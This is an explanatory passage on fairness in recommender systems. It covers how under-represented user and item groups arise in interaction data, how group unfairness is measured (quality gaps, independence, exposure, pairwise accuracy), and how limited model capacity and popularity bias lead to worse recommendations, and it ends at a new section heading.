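# Recommender systems and under-represented groups: how unfairness arises and how re-balancing, fairness penalties, adversarial training and counterfactual methods address it

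## How does a recommender learn, and who can be under-represented in its data?

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for one person from a catalogue too large to browse. Recommenders suggest products in shops, films and music on streaming services, and vacancies on job sites. Most of them learn from *interaction data*, the record of which users clicked, bought, watched or rated which items.

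Some users and items appear in that record far less often than others. An *under-represented group* is a set of users or items that share an attribute and supply a small part of the interaction data. That attribute, such as a user's age or the gender of a book's author, is the *group attribute*, which many papers call the sensitive or protected attribute. A system may serve the groups with more data better than the rest. Whether it does, and what engineers can do about it, depends a good deal on how the system learns.

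### What a missing interaction means

Some interaction data is explicit, such as a viewer's four-star rating of a film. Far more is implicit, recorded as people shop, browse and watch. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a recommender for television shows from viewing records alone, and they note that such records reveal little about dislike. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been busy when it was on. Positive records are unreliable too, since a viewer can fall asleep with the television on and a purchase can be a gift.

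In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of more than 180 papers, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) call the problem with blanks in the interaction data *exposure bias*. Users can interact only with items they come across, which depend partly on what an earlier recommender showed them.

A system that learns from implicit data cannot simply skip the blanks, because it would then have nothing but positive examples. The solution of Hu and colleagues was to treat each blank as a very weak "no". Their model aims at a preference of 1 if the user watched any of a show and 0 otherwise, and it weights each of these targets by a confidence

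$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha\, r_{ui}$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the number of times user $u$ watched show $i$ in full. Setting $\alpha$ to 40 worked well for them. A blank then carries a confidence of 1 and a single complete viewing a confidence of 41, so the model pays little for getting a blank wrong. It still pays something. If an earlier system never showed an item to some group of users, their blanks go on counting, faintly, as evidence that they do not want it.

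### From interactions to a ranked list

Learning from past behaviour alone is called *collaborative filtering*. It assumes that people who agreed in the past will tend to agree again. The main alternative, content-based filtering, uses descriptions of the items, such as the hundreds of musical traits that analysts at the internet radio service Pandora score for each song. Collaborative filtering has two classic forms, and a toy table of star ratings can illustrate both.

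| | Space film | Robot film | Spy film | Romance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleo | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | ? | 3 | 1 |
| Eve | ? | ? | ? | 4 |

*Nearest-neighbour methods* fill a gap from similar cases. In the version that compares items, the predicted rating is an average of the user's own ratings of similar items, weighted by how similar they are:

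$$\hat r_{ui} = \frac{\sum_{j} s_{ij}\, r_{uj}}{\sum_{j} s_{ij}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$, often the correlation between their ratings, and the sums run over the few items most similar to $i$ that user $u$ has rated. For example, among the three people who rated the robot film, its ratings correlate almost perfectly with the space film's (1.00 after rounding) and fairly strongly with the spy film's (0.76). Dev gave those two films 5 and 3 stars, so his predicted rating for the robot film is (1.00 × 5 + 0.76 × 3) / 1.76, or about 4.1 stars. The method can't predict Eve's rating of the robot film because she hasn't rated any similar films. She has rated only the romance, whose ratings are negatively correlated with the robot film's.

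*Matrix factorisation* represents every user and every item by an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives a typical length of 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is the dot product of the user's and the item's embeddings, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If Dev's embedding were (2.0, 0.5) and the robot film's (2.0, 0.4), the prediction would be 4.0 + 0.2 = 4.2 stars.

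Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. Training searches for the embeddings that best reproduce the ratings already on record, by making the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\min_{p,\,q} \sum_{(u,i)\in\kappa} \left(r_{ui} - q_i^{\top} p_u\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

In this objective, $p_u$ is the user's embedding, $q_i$ is the item's embedding, $r_{ui}$ is the true rating, and $\kappa$ is the set of user-item pairs with a known rating. The first part is the squared prediction error. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages large numbers in the embeddings, which keeps the model from memorising the training data. Textbooks call this regularisation. Fairness penalties often go by the same name, but this term is unrelated to fairness.

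A common training procedure goes through the known ratings one at a time, computes the error on each, and adjusts the two embeddings slightly to reduce it. Each rating contributes one error term, so a user with 200 ratings contributes 200 terms and a user with 3 ratings contributes 3.

The learned dimensions can correspond to traits that nobody entered. When Koren and colleagues factorised Netflix's film ratings, without using data on viewers' gender, the most important dimension had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end, and serious films with strong female leads at the other.

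The system predicts a score for each item available to a user, ranks the items by score, and shows the top few, perhaps ten. An item that scores even slightly below the cut-off is not shown to that user at all.

Newer systems replace the dot product with neural networks, and some use language models to summarise a user's tastes, reorder candidate items or write the list of recommendations directly. The tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) describes models that generate the code of the next item to recommend, much as a language model generates the next word. Imbalance can still enter these systems through interaction data, but *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds two more sources, the language model's pretraining text and the wording of the prompt.

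### The user side and the item side

A recommender has people on two sides, and they want different things from it. Users want high *recommendation quality*, which is how well the recommended items match what the user wants. The concern for users is whether this quality is lower on average for some groups than for others, for example for women than for men, or for older users than for younger ones.

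Authors, musicians, teachers and sellers want an audience, so the concern on the item side is *exposure*, the share of users' attention that an item or group of items receives from its places in the recommendation lists. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online course platform where American teachers give more than 40% of the courses. The remaining courses come from 73 countries, and users rarely see them recommended or enrol in them. Teachers in those countries lose out, even though the students may be content with their lists.

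Ma and colleagues warn that better personalisation for users can widen the differences in exposure between providers. They also point out that few item-side studies examine social groups, partly because data on providers' protected attributes is rarely available.

### Three ways to be under-represented

In the simplest case, a group is under-represented because it has few members. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, call this *population imbalance* and use a university course recommender as their running example. Women earned 18% of US bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2010, so most past ratings of computer-science courses come from men.

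Counting people by gender can miss an under-represented group. In the imbalanced population that Yao and Huang simulated, half of the students are women and half are men, but women who enjoy science and engineering make up 10% of the total, while men who enjoy them make up 40%.

A group can also have many members but little data on each. In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied three datasets of Amazon reviews. In the beauty products dataset, about 15% of users had ten or more interactions in the training data, and only 1.4% had thirty or more. The researchers labelled the most active 5% of users in each dataset the advantaged group and everyone else the disadvantaged group, then ran four standard recommenders. All four gave the advantaged group better recommendations on average. The results were similar when the researchers instead chose the top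 5% by total spending or by the price of their most expensive purchase.

"Under-represented" is a slightly awkward word for 95% of the customers, who may together supply most of the data. Each of them, like Eve with her single rating, supplies only a little.

In the remaining case, which is harder to spot, a group is numerous and active, but its members' records include few of the items they would like best. Yao and Huang's term *observation bias* covers this case, along with other differences in how likely each kind of user is to rate each kind of item. In their simulation, they assigned each type of student a probability of rating each type of course, loosely modelled on the courses that people encourage students to take. Women who enjoy science and engineering rate any given course in those subjects with probability 0.4, compared with 0.5 for men who do not enjoy them. Yao and Huang assumed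 these probabilities rather than measuring them, but the example shows how the data can contain more ratings of a course from people it does not suit than from people it does.

Past recommendations can perpetuate such a gap. If advisers or algorithms rarely suggest engineering courses to women, few women take or rate them, so the next system has little evidence that more women would have liked them.

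Items can be under-represented in similar ways. Books by a particular group of authors may be few in the catalogue, or plentiful but with only a handful of readers each, or widely read by one audience but never shown to another that would have enjoyed them.

These cases need different remedies. An engineer can give extra weight to a small group's ratings, but weighting cannot make up for ratings that users never gave.

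### Unfairness, and four families of remedy

Unfairness is a judgement about a system's results, so it is distinct from under-representation in the data. The survey by Chen and colleagues calls a system unfair if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups" in favour of others. "Systematically" excludes the occasional bad list. The wording goes back to a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, which explains what "unfairly" means. In the passage quoted by Atomic Object's *Bias in Computer Systems, and Beyond*, discrimination is unfair when a system denies someone an opportunity or a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable grounds. This definition doesn't specify which differences between groups to measure, and researchers have proposed many incompatible answers.

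Chen and colleagues sort most of the remedies into four families:

- *Re-balancing* changes the make-up of the training data, or of the finished list, so that groups count in chosen proportions.
- A *fairness penalty* is an extra term in the training objective that grows with measured unfairness, so that the model trades some accuracy for a smaller gap.
- *Adversarial training* pits the recommender against an *adversary*, a second model that tries to guess a user's group from the embedding, and trains the recommender to make it fail.
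- *Causal modelling* aims at *counterfactual fairness*, the condition that a person's recommendations would be the same had that person belonged to another group, all causal consequences included.

Another common way to sort the methods is by when they act. Jin and colleagues put re-sampling of the data before training and re-ranking of the finished list after it, so re-balancing can happen at either stage. Fairness penalties, adversarial methods and most causal methods act during training.

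*Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the practical consequences of intervening before, during or after training. Corrected data can be used to train any model, but the data can be altered only where the law and the technology allow it, and the loss in accuracy is hard to predict. Methods that act during training usually offer the finest control over the balance between accuracy and fairness, but they make the optimisation problem harder and may not find the best solution. Re-ranking leaves the model unchanged, but it usually requires knowing each person's group at the moment of recommendation.

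Counterfactual fairness fits this scheme least well, because it is a condition to satisfy rather than a technique. Researchers have pursued it by altering the data, adding penalties and training against an adversary, so a method can belong to two of the four families.

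## How is unfairness to a group measured?

*Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023) lists more than twenty measures of unfairness to users alone. Most of them check either that a system serves groups equally well or that it gives them the same scores or recommendations. These aims conflict when groups want different things, so a system can look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

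### Gaps in quality and in error

The most direct user-side measure is the *quality gap*, the difference in average recommendation quality between two user groups. To measure quality, researchers hold back some of each user's interactions from training and then check how high the system ranks the held-back items. The usual score is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which for a list of ten items is

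$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{rel_j}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

Here $rel_j$ is 1 if the item in position $j$ is one of the held-back items and 0 if it is not. $Z$ is the value of the sum for the best possible list, so a perfect list scores 1. Before the division by $Z$, a held-back item adds 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. For groups $G$ and $H$, the quality gap is then

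$$\text{Gap} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{u\in G}\text{NDCG}_u - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{u\in H}\text{NDCG}_u$$

Many papers drop the sign, which hides which group is worse off.

If a system predicts star ratings, researchers can compare prediction errors instead. Yao and Huang proposed four ways to do so. For each item $j$, let $e_{Gj}$ be the average predicted rating minus the average true rating among the members of $G$ who rated it, and define $e_{Hj}$ likewise. With $n$ items, the four measures are

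$$U_{\text{value}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \left|e_{Gj} - e_{Hj}\right| \qquad U_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \Big|\,|e_{Gj}| - |e_{Hj}|\,\Big|$$

$$U_{\text{under}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \Big|\max(0,-e_{Gj}) - \max(0,-e_{Hj})\Big|$$

$$U_{\text{over}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \Big|\max(0,e_{Gj}) - \max(0,e_{Hj})\Big|$$

*Value unfairness* is large when the system overrates items for one group and underrates them for the other. *Absolute unfairness* compares only the size of the errors. *Underestimation unfairness* suits cases where missed recommendations do the most harm, such as when a strong student never hears of a subject she would excel in. *Overestimation unfairness* matters more when users must spend time on every suggestion, because poor suggestions waste more of one group's time than the other's.

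Absolute unfairness can miss a gap in accuracy between groups because it averages each group's errors before dropping their sign, so a +2 error for one woman cancels a −2 error for another. Yao and Huang describe a case where predictions for women are off by 2 points in either direction and predictions for men are within 1 point. They expect absolute unfairness to be high there, while value unfairness may be low. Their formulas rule this out, because absolute unfairness can never exceed value unfairness. If $a$ and $b$ are the two groups' average signed errors, the difference between $|a|$ and $|b|$ is never larger than the difference between $a$ and $b$. Vassøy and Langseth describe a later variant that avoids the cancelling by taking each user's absolute error before averaging.

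### Independence of scores

*Independence* means that scores carry no statistical information about the user's group, that is, $P(\hat r \mid g) = P(\hat r)$ for every group $g$. In *Recommendation Independence*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018) considered it for uses such as job matching, where socially sensitive information should not influence the outcome.

A crude test compares the two groups' average predicted scores, but equal averages can conceal different spreads. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares the whole distributions:

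$$KS = \sup_x \left|F_G(x) - F_H(x)\right|$$

$F_G(x)$ is the fraction of group $G$'s scores that are at or below $x$, and the distance is the largest difference between the two groups' fractions at any $x$. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when every score in one group is lower than every score in the other. Suppose a system predicts 3 stars for every woman, 1 star for half of the men and 5 stars for the other half. Both groups average 3 stars, but at $x = 2$ the fractions are 0 for women and 0.5 for men. No $x$ gives a larger difference, so the distance is 0.5.

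A distance of 0 between two groups' score distributions does not rule out stereotyping if the researcher pools the scores of all items. Suppose a system predicts that every woman will give a nursing course 5 stars and an engineering course 1 star, and predicts the reverse for every man. The pooled distributions are identical, but comparing the groups item by item shows a difference of 4 stars on each course.

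Yao and Huang object to independence as a goal because tastes differ between groups. In MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, women gave musicals an average of 3.79 stars and men 3.58. Making the scores independent of gender would discard that information. The case for independence is stronger for jobs, where past behaviour may reflect discrimination. A system that learns from that behaviour may keep recommending lower-paid work to one gender.

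### An example where the measures disagree

Suppose women's true ratings of an engineering course average 4 stars and men's average 3. System A predicts 3.5 for everyone. System B predicts the correct average for each user's gender, and System C predicts one star below that average.

| | Prediction for women | Prediction for men | Difference in average score | Value unfairness | Absolute unfairness | Under-estimation | Over-estimation |
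|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| System B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

System A satisfies independence perfectly, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0, and System B violates it as badly as possible, with a distance of 1. System B does better on value unfairness, which captures the harm of misjudging preferences. Here, System A underestimates how much women would like the course and overestimates how much men would. Independence captures the harm of steering, which occurs under System B because a user's gender determines how strongly the system promotes the course to them. Which harm matters more depends on the source of the one-star difference. System B is better if the difference reflects what people enjoy, but there is a case for System A if it reflects who was encouraged in the past.

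Absolute unfairness is 0 for System A because the two half-star errors are the same size. System C scores 0 on all four error measures even though it serves everybody badly, so a gap between groups means little unless the paper also reports how good the recommendations are.

### Three meanings of "demographic parity"

In most work on fairness in machine learning, demographic parity means equal rates of positive predictions:

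$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid H)$$

In a recommender, demographic parity might mean showing an advertisement for a well-paid job to the same proportion of women and men. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same name for the quality gap, the difference in recommendation quality between groups. For items, it can also mean equal average exposure. A reader who sees "demographic parity: 0.02" in a table needs to look up the formula, because the usual version doesn't measure whether the recommendations are good, and Boratto and colleagues' version doesn't measure whether the groups see the same things.

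### Exposure of items

Users pay more attention to the top of a list than to the bottom. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), an item's exposure is

$$\text{Exposure}(i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the system puts item $i$ in position $j$, and $v_j$ is the attention that position receives. A group's *share of exposure* is its items' total exposure divided by the exposure of all items.

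Singh and Joachims give the example of a site that ranks six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, meaning that 80%, 79% and 78% of employers would find them suitable. The three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower, but ranking by relevance puts all the men first and gives them much more opportunity. By the formula above, the men receive 64% of the exposure and the women 36%. The paper's figure of 30% less exposure for the women is roughly the gap between those shares. Relative to the men, the women get 45% less.

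One remedy is to require equal average exposure for both groups. This condition takes no account of relevance. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would still demand equal attention for them, and about every second applicant in the list would be unsuitable. The alternative is to make exposure proportional to relevance:

$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(G)}{\text{Relevance}(G)} = \frac{\text{Exposure}(H)}{\text{Relevance}(H)}$$

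with both quantities averaged over the group. In the example, this would give the women 49% of the exposure. Under the original ranking, the men receive about 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance.

The first condition detects a lack of visibility, whatever its cause, and the second detects attention out of proportion to merit. But measured merit can itself reflect discrimination. Singh and Joachims point out that the men's small advantage might come from bias among 3% of employers, in which case a target based on exposure relative to relevance would include that bias.

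### Pairwise accuracy

Exposure relative to relevance requires a relevance figure for every item, and a personalised recommender rarely has one for each user. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, worked with pairs of items instead. Their *pairwise accuracy between groups* is the probability that the system ranks a clicked item from one group above an unclicked item from the other:

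$$A_{G>H} = P\big(\text{score}(i) > \text{score}(k) \,\big|\, i \in G \text{ clicked},\; k \in H \text{ not clicked}\big)$$

The system is fair in this sense if $A_{G>H} = A_{H>G}$. The comparison also holds constant how much the user engaged with the item after the click, so that clickbait does not count as a success.

Comparing items across groups matters because overall accuracy can hide a systematic preference. Take three songs from group G and three from group H. In one list, the order is G2, G3, H1, G1, H2, H3 and the user clicks G1. In another, the order is G1, G2, G3, H1, H2, H3 and the user clicks H1. In both lists, the clicked song ranks above two of the other five, so overall pairwise accuracy is 2/5. But G1 ranks above two of the three H songs, while H1 ranks above none of the G songs.

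Beutel and colleagues found this pattern in a large Google recommender, where the sensitive subgroup they studied made up about 0.2% of items. Overall, pairwise accuracy was 8.3% higher for other items than for the subgroup, but in comparisons between the two groups it was 35.6% higher. The system often ranked an item from the subgroup below one from outside it, even when the user wanted the subgroup item.

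They also proved that equal prediction error does not guarantee a fair ranking. Suppose users click 60% of the items in one group and 40% in the other, and the model predicts 0.6 for every item in the first group and 0.4 for every item in the second. The average squared error is 0.24 in both groups, but the model ranks every item in the first group above every item in the second.

### What can mislead

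A small group may have too few test users for a reliable average. Only two public datasets met Boratto and colleagues' conditions, which included a recorded group attribute and at least 200,000 ratings, and one of them has only 268 users. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026), average NDCG was about 0.12 to 0.26 on three of the four datasets, with a standard deviation between users of about 0.2. If NDCG varied as much among the 268 users and 30 of them belonged to a minority, chance alone could produce a gap of 0.08 between the groups, which is large relative to those averages.

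A larger test set does not help if it shares the training data's bias. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment that compared ratings of randomly chosen items with ratings of items that users had picked themselves. People tended to rate what they liked, and were more likely to rate items they found especially good or especially bad. Researchers usually take test data from the same recorded ratings, so the test data have the same gaps. If past systems never showed engineering courses to women, a new system that correctly suggests one will be marked wrong, while a system that repeats the old pattern will look accurate. Yao and Huang avoided this problem in their simulation because they knew every student's true preferences.

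Beutel and colleagues ran a live experiment to keep the ranking model from influencing which items were compared or where they appeared. For a small percentage of requests, they picked two items at random from the candidates found by an earlier stage of the system, put them in positions two and three in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. The method requires access to a running service and cannot detect unfairness in how the earlier stage selects candidates.

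The choice of groups can also distort the result. Many of the fairness methods that Boratto and colleagues tested can handle only two groups, so the researchers merged MovieLens's seven age bands into two groups as equal in size as possible, while acknowledging that neither age nor gender is binary. Equal groups are convenient for statistics, but merging can put a small band of older users in a group where younger people outnumber them. A measure based on the variance of quality across groups can keep all seven bands.

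Comparing users by one attribute at a time can miss unfairness to groups defined by two. Suppose that average NDCG is 0.30 for young women and older men, and 0.20 for older women and young men, with equal numbers in each group. Women and men both average 0.25, as do young and older users, so the quality gap is zero by gender and by age, even though half of the users get much worse recommendations than the other half.

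### Measures that behave badly

Until recently, researchers often proposed fairness measures without checking how they behave. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) examines a wide range of these measures and identifies several faults. Some measures can be undefined, for instance because they divide by zero. Others have a best or worst score that no set of recommendations can reach. For example, if 100 users each receive ten recommendations from a catalogue of 5,000 items, at least 4,000 items get no exposure, so perfect equality is impossible. Some measures also fail to respond to changes in the recommendations that ought to affect them.

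The 2026 study by Rampisela and colleagues looked at fairness between individual users, which can be measured without a group attribute. One existing measure is based on envy, the extra quality a user would have gained from someone else's list. The version that takes each user's greatest envy stayed at or below 0.0052 for all seven recommenders they tested, so it barely distinguishes between them. The standard deviation of quality across users has a worse problem, because it tends to favour poor recommenders. On a dataset of shared videos, the recommender with the lowest average NDCG (0.009) also had the lowest standard deviation, because almost all users got similarly poor lists. The measure that Rampisela and colleagues propose weights differences in quality by how similar the users' histories are. This is closer to treating like users alike, but its scores also favoured the weakest recommender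 on that dataset.

On the item side, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, examined the common practice of summing up exposure in a single number, such as the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality. They compared it with the generalised entropy index:

$$\text{GEI}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{s_1^{\alpha} + s_2^{\alpha} + \dots + s_M^{\alpha}}{M} - 1\right)$$

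$M$ is the number of providers (sellers, publishers or breweries, for example). $s_j$ is the average exposure of provider $j$'s items divided by the mean of that figure over all providers, so a provider at the mean has $s_j = 1$. The index is 0 when all providers have the same exposure. It gives more weight to the least-exposed providers when $\alpha$ is low and to the most-exposed when $\alpha$ is high. When $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, the formula takes limiting forms that use logarithms.

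The choice of $\alpha$ can reverse the ranking of two methods. On a dataset of beer reviews, the re-ranking method FairRec looked fairer than ElasticRank by the Gini coefficient (0.666 against 0.683) and by the index at $\alpha = 0$ (0.893 against 1.222). At $\alpha = 2$, ElasticRank looked fairer (1.561 against 1.952).

The Gini coefficient can improve while the providers at the bottom do worse. On Amazon video-game data, a method called FOCF improved the Gini coefficient from 0.918 to 0.894, but the index at $\alpha = 0$ rose from 9.5 to 13.2. A provider with no exposure would make this index infinite, so the researchers add a tiny constant to every provider's exposure, and the result depends heavily on that constant. With the constant they chose, the index largely reflects how many providers received no exposure, so its rise probably means that FOCF left more providers with none.

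The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups of providers and inequality within them. Two re-ranking methods, CPFair and PMMF, had similar totals on the Amazon data at $\alpha = 0$ (0.35 and 0.30). When Li, Feng and colleagues grouped providers by catalogue size, most of CPFair's inequality was within the groups, while PMMF's was more evenly divided. Comparing group averages would therefore miss most of the inequality that CPFair leaves. The split also depends on how providers are grouped. On data from the games shop Steam, inequality between groups usually made up a much larger share of the total when the researchers grouped publishers by interactions per game instead of catalogue size. They did not group providers by any social attribute such as gender.

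## How can unequal representation lead to worse recommendations?

Suppose that 100 people rate the same film. Ninety give it 4 stars, ten give it 2, and the system can make only one prediction for all of them. Training looks for the prediction $x$ with the smallest total squared error:

$$L(x) = 90\,(4-x)^2 + 10\,(2-x)^2$$

Total squared error is lowest when the prediction is 3.8, the average rating. The ninety people in the majority each rated 0.2 above that and the ten in the minority each rated 1.8 below it, so the differences total 18 in each direction and cancel out. The squared error is 0.04 for each person in the majority and 3.24 for each person in the minority, 81 times as large.

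The formula gives every error equal weight, and nine-tenths of the errors come from the majority. A prediction of 3 would give everyone the same squared error of 1, but it would raise the average squared error from 0.36 to 1.

All of this depends on the model making a single prediction for both groups. A model that can distinguish the groups predicts 4 for one and 2 for the other, with zero error for everyone, even though the data are just as imbalanced as before. It doesn't need anyone's group attribute if the two groups also rate other films differently.

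Unequal numbers therefore do harm when the model also has too little data or too little *capacity*, the number of different patterns of taste it can represent. Suppose the model does separate the groups, but individual ratings vary around each group's true average with a standard deviation of 1 star. An average of ninety ratings will typically be off by about 0.11 stars, and an average of ten by about 0.32. The minority still tends to get the worse prediction, but its error is much smaller than before and shrinks as ratings accumulate.

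### Too few dimensions for everyone's tastes

In matrix factorisation, the length of the embeddings limits how much the model can represent. For example, suppose 100 users rate two films, and ninety like only film A (a 1 for A and a 0 for B) while ten like only film B. Embeddings of two numbers can reproduce these ratings exactly, with one number for each taste. If each embedding is a single number, the best fit reproduces the majority's ratings and predicts 0 for both films for the minority. Its total squared error is 10, one for each minority user, whereas fitting the minority instead would give an error of 90.

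*Singular value decomposition* extends this reasoning to tables of any size. It splits a table into separate patterns, each linking certain users with certain items, and gives each pattern a strength called its singular value. The patterns here have strengths of √90 (about 9.5) and √10 (about 3.2). The closest approximation with embeddings of length $k$ keeps the $k$ strongest patterns and drops the rest.

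Which patterns survive depends on how tastes divide within a group as well as on the group's size. If the ninety split into three tastes of thirty people each, each of those patterns has a strength of about 5.5, and the minority's is still the weakest. If they split into eighteen tastes of five people, each has a strength of only 2.2, so the minority's pattern is the strongest and the first to be kept.

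Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, proved a general result of this kind. It has three conditions:

- The groups have separate tastes. Users divide into a majority and a minority, items divide into two matching sets, and everyone would rate all of the other group's items 0.
- There is a gap in strength. The weakest pattern in the majority's ratings is stronger than the strongest pattern in the minority's.
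- The system keeps only patterns stronger than some threshold $\alpha$, which stands for how much it can afford to learn, and $\alpha$ falls inside that gap.

If $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s true rating of item $i$, and $\text{top}(u)$ is the item that the system recommends first, then

$$r_{u,\,\text{top}(u)} = \begin{cases} \max_i r_{ui} & \text{if } u \text{ is in the majority} \\ 0 & \text{if } u \text{ is in the minority} \end{cases}$$

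The system recommends every majority user their favourite item and every minority user an item they do not want at all. Because the groups have no items in common, the patterns in the full table are the majority's patterns plus the minority's. The threshold keeps all of the majority's patterns and none of the minority's, so the system reproduces the majority's ratings exactly and predicts 0 for every minority user on every item. All items then tie for a minority user, and the system breaks the tie by choosing the most popular one, which belongs to the majority's set.

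The tie-breaking rule is an assumption, though a system that predicts 0 for everything has little other basis for choosing what to recommend. Assuming that the groups' tastes are completely separate is a stronger assumption, but Fedorova and colleagues prove similar results for groups whose tastes overlap. They also found the same tendency in a language model they trained on Goodreads data to recommend young-adult books. The model mostly suggested popular books to readers who preferred niche ones.

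Items that few people choose can drop out in the same way. Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, examined how principal component analysis, which here amounts to keeping the strongest patterns, handled the listening records of 1,867 users of the music service Last.fm, covering 1,529 artists. For the most popular tenth of artists, it took 78 components on average to halve the error in reproducing who listens to them. For the least popular tenth it took 455, far more than the 20 to 100 dimensions that Koren and colleagues gave as typical for matrix factorisation. For the singer Claudia Leitte, it took more than 1,000 to bring the error below 20% of its starting value.

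Popular artists had a different problem. Some of the leading components each described a single popular artist, so the prediction for that artist depended mostly on whether the listener already played them. This reproduces the listening data very well but does not help find new listeners for that artist.

### Does adding dimensions help?

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, counted how many different rankings a model can produce. If each embedding is one number, every user with a positive number gets the same order of items and every user with a negative number gets the reverse. With two dimensions and ten items, their formula allows at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible orders. For lists of $K$ items from a catalogue of $n$, a model with $d$ dimensions can produce at most

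$$n^{\min(K,\,2d)}$$

different lists. For a ten-item list, the bound stops ruling anything out once $d$ reaches 5. Most real embeddings are much longer than that, so the practical question is which rankings training actually produces.

In experiments with films, songs and consumer reviews, the models with the shortest embeddings recommended items that were much more popular. Two models could also be almost equally accurate even though one covered far less of the catalogue. An engineer who compares them only on accuracy may reasonably pick the smaller model because it is cheaper to run.

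Other evidence suggests that longer embeddings are not enough. In *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) simulated 20,000 users and 500 items on five topics to study people with an unusual combination of interests. A minority of 20% liked one topic that nobody else liked, and liked one of the mainstream topics just as much. When the system recommended two items to each user, over 99% of the minority's recommendations came from the minority topic. If the recommendations had matched their true tastes, the figure would have been about 45%. No minority user received one item from each topic, although 30% of the ideal pairs would have mixed topics.

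This is the opposite of the error in the theorem by Fedorova and colleagues, where minority users receive only majority items. Here the system has learned the minority taste, but because majority users are indifferent to minority items, it places those items far from all others. One embedding therefore can't be close to both groups of items.

In a related simulation with more varied tastes, Guo and colleagues tried embeddings of up to 128 numbers. Prediction error fell, but dissimilar items did not appear together more often. With 64 numbers, they could usually construct an embedding that would have recommended a given unusual pair, so the model had enough capacity, but ordinary training did not find those embeddings.

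### Popularity and the strongest pattern

When a model can capture only one pattern, the most useful one is usually that active users choose popular items. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of recommender on three datasets and decomposed the scores from each into patterns. Across items, the strongest pattern was almost exactly proportional to the number of interactions each item had received. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.98 in every case, where 1 means exactly proportional.

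This becomes harmful because short embeddings drop weaker patterns, which gives popularity too large a share of the score. Training adds to the effect because the strongest pattern grows first, and many weaker ones are still growing when training stops. Lin and colleagues found that recommendations favoured popular items most heavily early in training and less later, though a marked preference usually remained.

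The result is *popularity bias*, the tendency to recommend popular items more often than their popularity in the data warrants. In data from the Chinese review site Douban, the most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of the interactions. A matrix factorisation model filled over 99.7% of its recommendations with these items, and more than 63% with the top 0.6%.

An earlier experiment also suggests that this pattern is the source. Khawar (2018), in *Matrix Factorization Equals Efficient Co-occurrence Representation*, removed the strongest pattern from the model. The model then recommended less popular items without losing accuracy.

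Popularity bias matters for under-represented groups because their favourites can rarely be popular overall. Among 100 users, a film that all ten members of a minority love has ten fans, while a film that half of the other ninety like has forty-five. Star ratings can widen this gap, because high ratings are concentrated on popular items. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this concentration in four datasets.

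Training can also stop too early for niche users. According to *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (2024), they need more passes through the training data than mainstream users before their recommendations are at their best. Stopping when average quality peaks will tend to suit mainstream users, because they are the larger group.

The strength of these effects varies between studies. Three research teams used similar methods on films, music and books but disagreed about which algorithms spread popularity bias and whether it affected people with niche tastes more. Daniil, Cuper and colleagues repeated all three studies in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2024) and traced much of the disagreement to the evaluation procedure. With the same data and the same definition of popularity, some algorithms showed the bias under one procedure but not under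 another.

### Too few neighbours

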